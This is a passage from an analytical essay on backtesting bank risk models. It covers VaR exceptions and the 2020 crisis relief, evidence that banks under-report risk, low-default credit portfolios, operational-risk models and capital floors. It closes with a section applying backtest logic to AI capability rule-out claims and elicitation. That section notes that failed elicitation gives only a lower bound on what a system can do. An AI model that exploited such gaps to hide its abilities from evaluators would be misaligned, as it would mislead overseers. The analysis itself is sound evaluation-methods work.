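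The Federal Reserve staff's evidence is also less one-sided than their conclusion. They argue that even good models struggled because market behaviour had changed, citing a rise in the GARCH coefficient on the latest surprise from 0.29 to 0.39. But that rise is about the size of the statistical error in the second estimate, so it could easily be chance. They acknowledge that banks tend to report cautious VaR figures, which may have reduced the banks' exceptions in March and made their models look better against the benchmarks. Much of the staff's data is confidential, and they were assessing a decision by their own institution.

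The larger worry is that repeated relief would weaken the test. Slow models have most of their exceptions in crises, as they did in 1998 and 2007–9. If supervisors exclude those months each time, the backtest will mainly cover periods when a slow model looks accurate. Banks that expect relief would also have less reason to pay for a faster model.

Freezing the multipliers in spring 2020 seems right, since nobody could yet tell whether exceptions came from faulty models or bad luck, and waiting did little harm. The blanket exclusion that followed in the United States is harder to defend because it removed every bank's exceptions for the same 16 days, however quickly its model had adapted. The EU's case-by-case condition is closer to the 1996 idea that a bank should prove its model sound, although it relies on supervisors to demand that proof. A better version would also have required banks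 to update their models to get relief, as the Committee suggested for a regime shift.

### Which rules apply in late 2026

In late 2026, banks that use internal models in the EU, the UK and the United States still follow the older framework, with one addition since 1996. After the 2008 crisis, regulators added stressed VaR, which a bank calculates from the worst market period for its portfolio. The multiplier applies to both VaR figures, so exceptions measured against the ordinary VaR also raise the capital for stressed VaR, which the backtest does not check.

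| Place | Rule in late 2026 | Start of the new models rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU | VaR and stressed VaR, multiplier of 3 to 4 | January 2027 |
| UK | VaR and stressed VaR, multiplier of 3 to 4 | January 2028 |
| United States | VaR and stressed VaR, multiplier of 3 to 4 | None set in the March 2026 proposal |

The EU date follows from the European Commission's plan for three years of temporary measures ending in December 2029. The UK date comes from the Bank of England.

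The European Parliament and Council asked the Commission in 2020 to consider whether supervisors should have the power to exclude exceptions in later crises too. Samuel Wilkes reported in *FRTB Special report 2020* (2020) that the head of the ECB's supervisory arm wanted legislators to trust supervisors with these decisions.

The new framework should make some of this relief unnecessary. It bases capital on expected shortfall in a past crisis, so the requirement should not jump whenever markets become volatile. But Wilkes called backtesting "still a problem", because exceptions would still raise the multiplier. Trading desks that failed their own backtests would also lose permission to use their models, which would usually raise their capital requirements. In another shock like March 2020, supervisors would have to decide which exceptions to count and which desks could keep using their models.

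## How banks respond to the penalty

A bank decides how high a VaR to report before supervisors judge its exceptions. Reporting a lower VaR cuts its required capital almost at once. The penalty comes later, and only if losses exceed the reported VaR often enough to raise the multiplier or make the supervisor withdraw the model. A bank that is short of capital may therefore find it worthwhile to report a lower VaR.

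### What a bank gains by understating VaR

The Basel Committee's probabilities show roughly how good the bargain is. The following calculation is an illustration rather than a finding from the literature, and it assumes that trading results are normally distributed, that days are independent and that the supervisor applies every add-on in the 1996 scale.

Suppose a bank reports a VaR whose true coverage is *c* and calls it a 99% VaR. Measured against the VaR it should have reported, its effective multiplier is

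*E*(*c*) = *M*(*c*) × *z*(*c*) / *z*(99%)

where *z*(*c*) is the number of standard deviations from the average to the loss at that coverage, and *M*(*c*) is the multiplier such a model receives on average. At 97% coverage, *z* is 1.88 instead of 2.33, so the bank reports 81% of its true VaR. The average multiplier is 3.63, and the effective one is 2.94. An honest bank's is 3.05, because bad luck sometimes brings it an add-on.

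| True coverage of the reported VaR | Reported VaR as a share of the correct one | Average multiplier | Effective multiplier | Effective multiplier with fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (honest) | 100% | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 98% | 88% | 3.32 | 2.93 | 2.72 |
| 97% | 81% | 3.63 | 2.94 | 2.61 |
| 95% | 71% | 3.94 | 2.79 | 2.36 |
| 90% | 55% | 4.00 | 2.20 | 1.75 |

Understating VaR lowers required capital at every coverage level in the table. The saving is only about 4% at 98% or 97% coverage, because the add-ons nearly offset the lower VaR. It grows to 9% at 95% and 28% at 90%, where the bank is almost always at the top multiplier of 4 and lowering VaR further brings no additional penalty. The last column uses Student's *t* with five degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution, and the savings are much larger, at 11% for 98% coverage and 14% for 97%.

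These are long-run averages, but a bank can also understate its VaR for a single quarter. If the bank with a true VaR of $50 million drops to 97% coverage for one quarter, it needs about $92 million less capital for roughly that long. The extra exceptions then stay in four successive quarterly counts, and each count raises its expected requirement by about $18 million for a quarter. These increases add up to about $72 million, which is less than the initial reduction.

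Because the multiplier stops at 4, only the threat of losing the model can deter a large understatement. Suppose the supervisor moves every red-zone bank to the standardised approach for a year. A bank with 95% coverage lands in the red zone about four years in five, so understating no longer lowers its average capital requirement if the standardised approach requires as little as 3% more capital than an honest model. At 97% coverage, the standardised approach would have to require about 23% more than an honest model to have the same effect. At 98%, it would have to require about 2.4 times as much, because the bank is in the red zone in only 3% of years. Even if the supervisor always carried out the threat, it would therefore do little to discourage a bank from understating its VaR by a tenth.

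### Banks with less equity have more exceptions

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures and exception counts from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 bank-quarters between 2002 and 2013, all with a 99% VaR. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from an accurate model over 63 trading days, although most of the exceptions came in 2007–9.

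Their test rests on a useful property of VaR. A bank that runs short of equity may take more risk or less, but an honest VaR moves with the risk, so the chance of an exception should stay at 1% a day. If exceptions become more common after a bank's equity falls, its VaR has become too low. They estimated

Exceptionsᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β × Equityᵢ,ₜ + λᵢ + δₜ + controls

for bank *i* and quarter *t*, where Equity is the logarithm of the bank's equity as a share of its assets. The term λᵢ absorbs any lasting difference between banks, such as a better modelling team, and δₜ absorbs anything that hits all banks in the same quarter, such as a market crash.

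A fall in equity of one standard deviation was followed by 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the average count. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to reporting a VaR about 20% too low. A VaR that low is roughly equivalent to the 97% model in the table, which should produce about 1.3 more exceptions a quarter than an accurate model, close to the 1.17 they found.

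The pattern was strongest where banks had the most to gain. It was more than twice as strong at banks with larger trading books, and nearly twice as strong after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5%, which makes raising new equity harder. In the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, one standard deviation less equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Capital based on VaR was substantial at these banks, averaging about $1.7 billion in 2008, or 4% of their core capital and about half of what they paid in dividends.

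### Were the models merely bad?

A bank with a poor model could lose money, see its equity fall and keep having exceptions without deliberately understating risk. Begley and colleagues tried to distinguish poor models from deliberate understatement at the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A green-zone bank has reason to be careful because a fifth exception brings scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank that expects to be in the yellow zone anyway already faces much of that penalty, so it has less to lose from reporting a low VaR. They argue that model quality should not change abruptly at the same boundary.

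Banks with three or fewer exceptions over the previous three quarters formed a green group, and those with four to eight formed a yellow group. The yellow group averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter and the green group 0.28. Among banks closer to the boundary, with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50, a ratio of almost five. The yellow group had only 24 observations, against 392 in the green group.

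The gap is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because models that adjust slowly could produce it too. In the earlier example, a bank's VaR never changes, and it has exceptions on 0.25% of days in calm years and 4% in turbulent ones, with four calm years in every five. If the calm or turbulence lasts for all four quarters, such banks with two or three exceptions in the first three quarters would average about 0.47 in the fourth, and those with four to seven would average about 2.49. These averages are close to the observed 0.50 and 2.48, partly by coincidence, but no bank in the example is responding to a penalty. The averages differ because a fourth exception is a sign that the bank is in a turbulent year.

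Begley and colleagues still found a significant gap between the groups after controlling for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all banks in a quarter. Equity also had a stronger effect in the yellow group than in the green one, although this estimate just missed the usual 5% significance level in the full sample (*p* = 0.06). They found no effect when they moved the boundary to other points, but this check helps less than it might, because a false boundary at six would also show no effect in the example above.

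They also excluded 2007, when market volatility first jumped, and in a separate test controlled for each bank's exceptions in the previous quarter, which could indicate a stale model. Equity still mattered in both tests. They think it unlikely that large banks, which recalibrate often, would be surprised quarter after quarter. But a bank using historical simulation with a two-year window can be surprised for two years, however often it adds new prices.

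Reported VaR should rise after volatile markets. It rose less at banks with low equity (*p* = 0.08), as one would expect if those banks chose less conservative assumptions. But when Begley and colleagues excluded the crisis from the sample and kept the bank and quarter terms, the effect of equity was indistinguishable from zero.

There is good evidence that the banks with the thinnest equity also had the least reliable VaR during the crisis. The evidence that they understated their risk deliberately is suggestive but not conclusive. Supervisors have reason to worry either way, because the capital shortfall falls on the banks least able to bear it, but a stiffer penalty would help only if the understatement was deliberate.

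### The choices inside the model

A bank can lower its VaR without falsifying anything, because the rules leave several choices open. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova used disclosures by 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 to estimate how each of three such choices relates to reported VaR and to exceptions.

| Choice | Option with the higher VaR | Reported VaR | Exceptions |
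|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation method | Monte Carlo, which generates random market scenarios | 10% higher | 57% fewer |
| Ten-day VaR | Multiplying a one-day VaR by √10 instead of estimating ten days directly | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| Price history | More than the required one year | 50% higher | 38% more |

The last row deserves little weight. Only one bank changed the length of its price history, so the estimate compares different banks. It controls for total assets but not for the size of the trading book, and banks with long histories may have had larger trading books. Their higher exception count also suggests that their models were not more cautious. The Monte Carlo estimate is more credible because it compares each bank with itself over time, though it is significant only at the 10% level.

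Mariathasan and colleagues found that banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the choices that raise VaR. None of the three choices had an economically meaningful effect on a bank's chance of incurring an add-on, so in most years a bank could pick the looser method and keep the capital saving. Supervisors seem to limit this when they have to approve a change. Low-equity banks were no more likely than others to get a looser model approved, although they were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to move to a tighter one. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), the version due to appear in a journal, adds that banks using a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

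### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, in what became known as the London Whale trades. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the office handled its risk limits. According to the passage that Common Dreams (2013) reproduces, analysts had concluded that the office's VaR model was too conservative, and the bank hurriedly adopted another in late January 2012, while the office was over its VaR limit. The new model gave a much lower VaR. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) recounts that JPMorgan returned to the old model after the trades went wrong.

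The analysts may have sincerely believed that the old model overstated risk, since many VaR models did in calm markets. But the timing gives people reason to doubt that conclusion, because the bank reached it in the same weeks that the old model's results called for cutting its positions. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* also records concern that the bank may not have adequately disclosed its risks after it changed its VaR reporting.

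*JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, a trade-press account of the Senate findings, reports that capital was part of the motive. The risk limit gave the office a separate reason to want a lower VaR, which brings a trader back under the limit and leaves room for more positions, whatever happens to the bank's capital. In 1997 Hendricks and Hirtle hoped that requiring banks to use their models in everyday management would keep banks honest about the figures, but at JPMorgan everyday use created another reason to want a lower figure.

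The backtest was too slow to do much about this, because a 250-day count at the end of March 2012 would have included only about two months of the new model's forecasts.

### Banks that report too much

Other banks appear to do the opposite. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, studied the six largest Canadian commercial banks. Over 7,354 trading days, accurate 99% models should have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. Pérignon and colleagues estimate that the banks overstated VaR by 19% to 79%, and attribute this to extreme caution and too little allowance for diversification between business lines.

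The add-ons cannot explain so much caution. On average they raise an honest bank's multiplier from 3 to about 3.05, which adds less than 2% to its capital requirement. A bank that raises its VaR by 19% to avoid them increases its requirement by about ten times as much. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks also want to avoid the scrutiny that comes with the yellow zone. This is more plausible, because a supervisor's questions can be worse for managers than a higher capital requirement. Some of the caution may also be only apparent, because Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their models against results that included fees and intraday trading income, which can hide exceptions.

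A bank that overstates its VaR can also loosen its model without being noticed. If its VaR is 25% too high, it can cut it by a fifth, save a fifth of its VaR-based capital and still have an accurate 99% model. Its exceptions would rise from almost none to two or three a year, which would give supervisors no grounds to object. This may be why Mariathasan and colleagues found that looser methods rarely led to add-ons. The same bank can therefore overstate its VaR for years and then, when markets turn and its equity falls, report far too little.

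### Designs for a better penalty

Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, works out what a penalty would have to look like to make a bank tell the truth. In her model, a bank knows the chance *ω* that its investment will fail and reports a chance *r* to the regulator. It must hold capital *K*(*r*), which rises with the reported risk, and it pays a penalty *T*(*r*) if the investment fails. A bank that is neutral towards risk gets

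1 − *K*(*r*) − *ωT*(*r*)

A bank reports its risk honestly only if reporting slightly less would save exactly as much capital as it adds in expected penalty. This condition is *K*′(*ω*) = −*ωT*′(*ω*), where *ω* is the probability that the investment fails, *K* is the capital requirement and *T* is the penalty after a failure. If an investment fails one time in four, each dollar of capital saved by reporting less risk must therefore add four dollars to the penalty after a failure. The penalty must be largest for banks that reported the least risk.

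The Basel add-on multiplies the VaR the bank reported, so a bank that understates its risk also shrinks its penalty. Ten exceptions add about $158 million to the capital requirement of a bank that reports a VaR of $50 million, but only about $126 million if it reports $40 million. Reporting the lower VaR does make ten exceptions more likely. A charge based on the size of the losses beyond VaR would not shrink if the bank reported a lower VaR.

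Sizova studied 252 model changes at 17 banks from 2002 to 2019. Of these, 146 lowered capital requirements. Where banks disclosed the amounts, a looser model saved more than $125 million in a quarter on average, while the add-ons cost about $11 million. She concludes that the add-ons do little to deter banks and that supervisors deter them mainly through their power over the model.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. The $11 million is an average over all quarters, and only about a tenth of them had an add-on, so an add-on cost about $110 million a quarter when it applied. Some of the looser models were presumably also more accurate. The evidence on how banks react to exceptions is fragile as well. In a 2021 draft of *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova found banks slightly more likely to adopt a stricter model after exceptions, but in 2022, with a different sample and method, she found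 them less likely to. Her warning that the new Basel rules halve the penalty is partly mistaken, because they also halve the base multiplier. Her conclusion about supervisors still agrees with the arithmetic above, in which the add-ons alone never make understating risk unprofitable.

Begley and colleagues propose a larger penalty when a bank, or the whole banking sector, is short of capital, since banks then gain the most from understating their risk. This makes sense, but regulators would have to raise requirements on the weakest banks in the middle of a crisis, and in March 2020 they did the reverse. Begley and colleagues' other idea, which would be easier to adopt, is for supervisors to compare each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter, to tell whether a market shock or the bank's own low VaR caused them. The largest US banks averaged 6.3 exceptions in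 early 2020, so a bank with fifteen would have had much more to explain than a bank with six. The comparison would fail if all banks loosened their models together, and Mariathasan and colleagues report signs that banks' models are becoming more alike.

Supervisors can also compare the models directly, without waiting for losses. The EU's banking authority runs regular benchmarking exercises. After one exercise, supervisors planned action against 14 banks, ranging from reviews of their VaR models to extra capital requirements, according to *Fourteen EU banks face sanctions for poor market risk models*. A bank can't attribute a low VaR estimate to luck in such a comparison, though the estimate may still be correct.

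In the mid-1990s, Paul Kupiec, who devised the test of exception counts, and James O'Brien proposed a more radical design called "pre-commitment". A bank would commit itself to a maximum trading loss for the next quarter, hold that amount as capital, and pay a penalty if it lost more. The supervisor would not need to approve the bank's model.

The size of the penalty then determines how cautious the bank is. Suppose each dollar of capital costs the bank *k* for the quarter, and each dollar of loss beyond its commitment *C* costs a fine of *f*. The bank chooses *C* to keep *kC* plus the expected fine as low as possible, and the best choice is the one for which

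Probability(loss > *C*) = *k*/*f*

If capital costs 2 cents per dollar committed and the fine is $2 per dollar of loss above the commitment, the bank commits to a loss that it expects to exceed in 1% of quarters. These charges apply the scoring rule for VaR in money, which gives the bank a reason to report the true figure.

A fixed fine would run into the problem that Begley and colleagues describe. If a shortage of equity raises the bank's cost of capital to 6 cents, its best commitment is one that it expects to exceed in 3% of quarters. The regulator would have to triple the fine to restore the original standard, and would collect the larger fine from a bank that has just made a large loss and has little equity to absorb it.

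## Bank risk models with too few outcomes to test

A supervisor could hardly check a bank's pre-commitment by watching its results, so the scheme relies on fining banks whose losses exceed the amount they committed to. If a bank committed to a loss that it expected to exceed in 1% of quarters, it would have to stay within that amount for about 75 years before anyone could be confident that the true rate was no higher than 1%.

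Many other figures used to set a bank's capital also have too few outcomes to test them against. Governments seldom default on their loans, and a bank may never have suffered a fraud large enough to sink it. Regulators' responses range from requiring deliberately cautious estimates to banning the models.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an event has probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no event in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the 95% confidence level, a tester rejects any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value is

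*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.

After 250 trading days without an exception, the daily probability of one could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, so a year without exceptions does not prove that a 99% VaR has 99% coverage. The bound is far looser for events that a bank can observe only once a year. Ten years without such an event are compatible with a yearly probability of up to 26%. Showing that a yearly loss has a probability below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without that loss, or about 4,700 years if it happened once in that time. No bank has a record that long, and most of it would not reflect the bank's current business.

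### Loans that rarely default

The Basel Committee's Basel II capital framework, issued in June 2004, let approved banks use their own credit ratings to calculate capital for loans. Under this internal ratings-based approach, a bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates each grade's probability of default over one year. Under the advanced version, it also estimates the loss given default, the share of the loan it would lose in a default.

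The Basel Committee's *Update on work of the Accord Implementation Group related to validation* (2005) described checking banks' credit risk estimates as "one of the greatest challenges" of Basel II. The hardest cases were low-default portfolios, such as loans to governments, banks and very large companies. Suppose a bank has 800 such borrowers and estimates that each has a 0.05% chance of defaulting in a year, when the true figure is 0.15%. If defaults are independent, the bank will see none in about 30% of years. A supervisor who objected after two or more defaults would catch the error in only about one year in three.

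Banks asked the Basel Committee what to do, and a subgroup answered in a September 2005 newsletter, *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework*. The Committee's current guidance is in *Credit risk* (2026). It accepts that backtesting may give no strong evidence for these portfolios, but it does not bar banks from modelling them. Banks can get more data by pooling records with other banks, merging neighbouring grades or using several years at once. They can also compare their ratings with those of rating agencies, with expert opinion, or with market prices such as bond spreads.

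Some borrowers, especially other banks, rarely default because somebody rescues them first. For these borrowers, the guidance also allows a bank to treat a fall to the lowest rating above default as a default, which gives it more events to learn from. It must then estimate how often such a fall would have led to a real default, and it has little data for that either.

### Using the upper bound as the estimate

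If a bank cannot reliably estimate the probability of default, the Basel Committee lets it use an upper bound on that probability in the capital formula. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) shows how to calculate this bound for each rating grade.

They assume only that the bank has ranked its grades correctly. In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A (the safest), 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, and none defaults. Grade A is at most as risky as the other two, so the most cautious assumption is that all three are equally risky. To estimate grade A's risk, the bank can therefore count all 800 borrowers. For grade B it can count only the 700 in B and C, because A may be safer, and for grade C only the 300 in C.

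| Grade | Borrowers counted | Bound after one clean year, independent defaults | Bound after one clean year, correlated defaults | Bound after five clean years, correlated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.16% |
| B | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% | 0.18% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.37% |

All the bounds are at the 95% level. The third column is the 3/*n* rule in its exact form. The other two allow for the fact that a recession hurts many borrowers in the same year. Pluto and Tasche write the yearly change in the value of a borrower's assets as

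*V* = √ρ × *S* + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

where *S* is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and ξ is the borrower's own luck. The borrower defaults if *V* falls below a threshold. A clean year may then mean only that the economy was strong. They set the correlation ρ at 12%, the lowest value in Basel II's formula for companies.

At that correlation, a year without defaults among 800 borrowers provides only about as much evidence as one among 230 independent borrowers. Five such years provide much more evidence because they cover five different states of the economy. A bank that wants to support a low default estimate therefore gains more from a long history than from a large portfolio in a single year.

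The bound depends heavily on the confidence level, which is a matter of judgement. With independent defaults, the bound for grade A is 0.09% at the 50% level and 0.86% at the 99.9% level. Pluto and Tasche prefer a moderate level, partly because the usual alternative, averaging past default rates, is also quite likely to give too low a figure. They suggest that supervisors might set one level for all banks, which seems necessary because a bank could otherwise reduce its capital requirement by choosing a lower level.

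The method's estimates can also look too high. If two borrowers in grade B and one in grade C default, the 95% bound for grade A rises to 0.97%, although nobody in grade A defaulted and the default rate for the whole portfolio was 0.375%. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) notes that critics found the method too conservative, but that practitioners seem to use it widely. The paper proposes a Bayesian method that needs no confidence level. This method still requires some judgement, because it starts from an assumption about how likely different default probabilities are before any data arrive.

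An upper bound protects a bank against its lack of data but does not detect a bad rating system. If a bank has put its riskiest borrowers in grade A, the calculation still treats them as the safest. Pluto and Tasche also doubted that their bounds would help much in backtesting, because a bank's ordinary estimates would normally be well below them.

### What the 2017 reforms removed from credit models

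In *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the Basel Committee stated that low-default exposures "cannot be modelled reliably or robustly". It withdrew the advanced version of the internal ratings-based approach for loans to banks, other financial institutions, and companies in groups with revenue above EUR 500 million. It withdrew all versions of the approach for shares that banks hold as investments.

Banks may still estimate the probability of default for those large borrowers, but regulators supply the loss given default. This compromise makes statistical sense because a record with no defaults puts an upper limit on the default rate but contains no information about how much the bank would lose in a default.

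Banks objected to the way the Committee drew the line. In an article that Credit Benchmark (2017) reproduces, Jacqueline Mills of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a trade body, called the definition of low-default portfolios "arbitrary". She wanted banks with enough data to be allowed to keep their models for companies of any size. Her objection had some merit, because revenue is only a rough guide to how many defaults a bank has seen. The final rules also left the choice of approaches unchanged for specialised lending, such as loans that finance a single project. Pluto and Tasche had given specialised lending as a prime example of a portfolio with too little data.

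### Operational risk at 99.9%

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes fraud, computer failures and fines for misconduct. Under Basel II's Advanced Measurement Approach, approved banks used their own models to estimate the total operational loss they should exceed in only one year out of a thousand.

Since no bank had a thousand years of data, each had to fit a curve to its ordinary losses and extend it. Small differences in the curve greatly change the resulting estimate. Suppose a bank's operational losses exceed $100 million in one year out of ten, and the chance of exceeding a larger amount *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α). The once-in-a-thousand-years loss is then $100 million × 100^(1/α).

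| Tail exponent α | Loss exceeded in one year out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 | $464 million |
| 2 | $1 billion |
| 1.5 | $2.2 billion |

If a bank estimates α from ten large losses, the standard error is about a third of the estimate. If the estimate is 2, the true value could easily be 1.5 or 3, so the bank's capital requirement could be less than half or more than twice what it needs.

Pooling ten clean years from each of 100 banks would reduce the 95% bound only to about 0.3%, still three times the target, and only if the banks' losses were independent. That assumption is doubtful because regulators often fine many banks for the same practice.

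The Basel Committee, in *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), blamed the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' figures hard to compare and had eroded confidence in capital ratios. In 2017 the Basel Committee added that requirements had been too low to cover some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that models had trouble predicting losses such as fines. It replaced the models, along with three simpler methods, with one formula:

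Operational-risk capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator component is an income-based measure that rises more than proportionally with a bank's size. The multiplier depends on the bank's own operational losses over the past ten years. Past losses therefore affect capital, but as an input to the formula rather than a test of a forecast.

Withdrawing the models seems right, because a bank could choose among figures that differed by a factor of several, and nobody could show which was correct. Nobody can test whether the formula covers 99.9% of years either, but its main advantage is that the bank cannot choose it. The switch is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about insufficient capital. According to *Op risk capital, quant year in review*, the Committee's impact study showed that it would cut operational-risk capital at the largest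 banks by 30% on average, with very different effects from bank to bank.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision still requires banks that use internal models for trading to model the risk that issuers of the bonds and shares they hold will default, using a 99.9% standard over one year. It acknowledges that "robust direct validation" of such a model through ordinary backtesting is impossible. It expects banks to rely more on stress tests, scenarios and checks of how the result changes when an assumption changes, and these must go beyond past events.

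The evidence for the final figure is equally poor for default models and operational-risk models. The different treatment is easier to justify because a default model has parts that can be checked separately. Banks must take correlations from at least ten years of credit spreads or share prices, and estimate default probabilities from at least five years of historical data. Operational-risk models have no comparable market data for a future fine or fraud. But checking the parts doesn't prove that the bank has combined them correctly, particularly if correlations rise in a crisis beyond anything in the data.

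### Floors

The 2017 reforms also limit how much banks can gain from the models they keep, most importantly through the output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure to which the capital ratio applies, cannot fall below 72.5% of the total under the standardised approaches. If those approaches give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At an 8% capital ratio, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion.

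A floor limits the damage from understated risk without having to detect it, so it helps even when no test could find the understatement. It also removes the reward for understating risk further once a model's figure is below the floor. If the floor is above $60 billion, a bank whose models already give $60 billion saves nothing by getting them down to $50 billion. However, that bank also gains little from honestly improving its models, and the protection is only as good as the formula that sets the floor.

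Regulators also set floors on individual estimates. In the trading book's default model, banks may not assign any issuer a default probability below 0.03%. To show from default counts that a probability is below this floor, a bank would need about 10,000 independent borrower-years without a default. The floor stops banks from claiming that an issuer is safer than they could plausibly prove, but it also means that a bond with a true probability of 0.01% needs as much capital as one with 0.03%. The riskier bond usually pays more interest, so the floor gives a bank some reason to prefer it.

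### Risk factors with too few prices

Under the new trading-book rules, banks must remove a risk factor from the expected shortfall model if it has too few observed prices. A price counts only if it comes from an actual trade or a firm quote at which someone was obliged to deal, not from the bank's own valuation. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision allows at most one price per day to count.

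The test checks only whether data exist. Twenty-four prices a year can be enough to pass, but on average fewer than one of them would fall in the worst 2.5% of days. After a factor passes, the bank may calibrate its model with different data, which supervisors can still reject as unsuitable.

For each factor that fails, the bank works out a stress scenario. The loss in that scenario must be at least as severe as the model's 97.5% expected shortfall in a year of market stress, and the bank must assume it needs at least 20 days to exit the position. If the bank cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. For a bond, that is its whole value, but for a call option the bank has sold on a share, there is no obvious maximum.

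For most factors, the bank combines the stress losses *S*ₖ as follows:

Charge = √[ (0.6 × Σ*S*ₖ)² + 0.64 × Σ*S*ₖ² ]

Four factors with a stress loss of $10 million each produce a charge of about $29 million. Adding the losses would give $40 million, and treating them as independent would give $20 million. The multiplier that rises with exceptions does not apply to this charge, so backtest results do not affect it.

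The charge gives banks a reason to find more prices, for instance from data vendors, and to split their risks. A bank that holds a small company's bonds can model the average yield spread of similar bonds, for which there are plenty of prices, and pay the stress charge only on the difference between that average and the company's own spread.

A bank can also pool the prices of neighbouring maturities into wider groups, but this makes the risk model cruder and can cause the desk to fail the profit-and-loss attribution test. Each test therefore makes the other somewhat harder to game. The Committee banned internal models for market risk altogether for securitisations, which repackage pools of loans.

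In a crisis, trading may also fall so far that many factors fail the test at once for lack of prices. Supervisors may keep treating these factors as modellable only in extraordinary circumstances, and the Committee does not want this to reduce capital requirements.

### Comparing banks on the same portfolio

The Committee's 1994 method of having banks measure the risk of the same hypothetical portfolio also works for credit models. Credit Benchmark's *Ex Ante PD and LGD estimates* (2016) quotes the Committee's summary of a July 2013 study, which found "notable dispersion" in the default probabilities and loss rates that banks assigned to the same exposures. The Committee thought the shortage of default data was probably one of the main reasons. Credit Benchmark sells pooled credit estimates, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the finding is the Committee's.

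If one bank puts a company's default probability at 0.05% and another puts it at 0.5%, at least one estimate is wrong, and the supervisor can see this before the company defaults. The comparison does not show which estimate is wrong. The higher one may come from a careful bank, and a supervisor who treats distance from the average as a fault could push that bank towards a less accurate estimate.

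Agreement between banks is much weaker evidence. An error that all banks share moves their estimates together, so the spread between banks reveals only the errors specific to each one. If every bank applied the Pluto and Tasche method to the same 800 borrowers and assumed independent defaults, all of them would report the same bound of 0.37% for grade A. With a correlation of 12%, the bound should be 1.31%, more than three times as high.

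Shared errors are likely because banks learn from the same past crises, buy data from the same vendors and work under the same rules. In the financial crisis, all five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied had too many exceptions, although they did not all use the same method. Benchmarking can also create shared errors. If supervisors question only the banks with the lowest risk estimates, banks can avoid questions by staying near the middle, and the typical estimate can fall without any bank standing out.

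A hypothetical portfolio is more useful when real prices exist for its contents. The Basel Committee suggests that a bank can invent a portfolio that depends heavily on one risk factor, forecast its returns and compare them with what the market then did. This is a genuine backtest because it uses real market outcomes. The Committee also requires a bank that has too little data on an instrument and substitutes a similar one to use hypothetical portfolios to check that the substitute gives cautious results. But inventing portfolios of 800 borrowers who have never defaulted still leaves a bank with no defaults to compare with its estimate.

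## Whether AI capability claims meet the conditions of a backtest

A bank that lends to 800 safe companies will eventually see some of them default. But AI companies make claims that may remain unsettled however long anyone waits. For example, when they release a new system, they may say it could not replace a leading weapons scientist, and they choose its safeguards partly on that basis.

AI capability claims refer to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI sets them in its Preparedness Framework. A rule-out claim is a statement that a system lacks a named ability or stays below a threshold.

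Testers support a rule-out claim by trying to make the system do the thing in question and failing. Elicitation is the effort they put into this, through prompting, tools or further training. A system that fails with one prompt may succeed with a better one, with more time, or after extra training that stops it from refusing. If *s*(*m*, *e*) is the score that system *m* gets with method *e*, its ability is the best score that any method could produce:

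*A*(*m*) = max over all *e* of *s*(*m*, *e*)

Testers can try only some methods, so their best score is a lower bound on *A*(*m*). Repeated failures therefore cannot prove a rule-out claim, though one success refutes it.

Repeating a failed method gives only limited evidence that a model lacks a capability. By the 3/*n* rule, a hundred failures in a hundred attempts imply that the method works at most about 3% of the time, but they give no evidence about methods that nobody tried. Even a 3% success rate may be too high, because someone who can recognise a success and try a hundred times would succeed at least once with a probability of about 95%.

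### What makes the bank test work

Counting a bank's exceptions is informative because trading meets six conditions, at least roughly:

- The bank states a number in the evening and cannot change it the next day.
- The outcome arrives within a day, whatever the bank forecast.
- A year contains about 250 similar trials.
- The result does not depend on how hard anyone looks for it.
- The forecaster stays much the same from one trial to the next.
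- The bank normally survives an exception, so its supervisor can learn from it.

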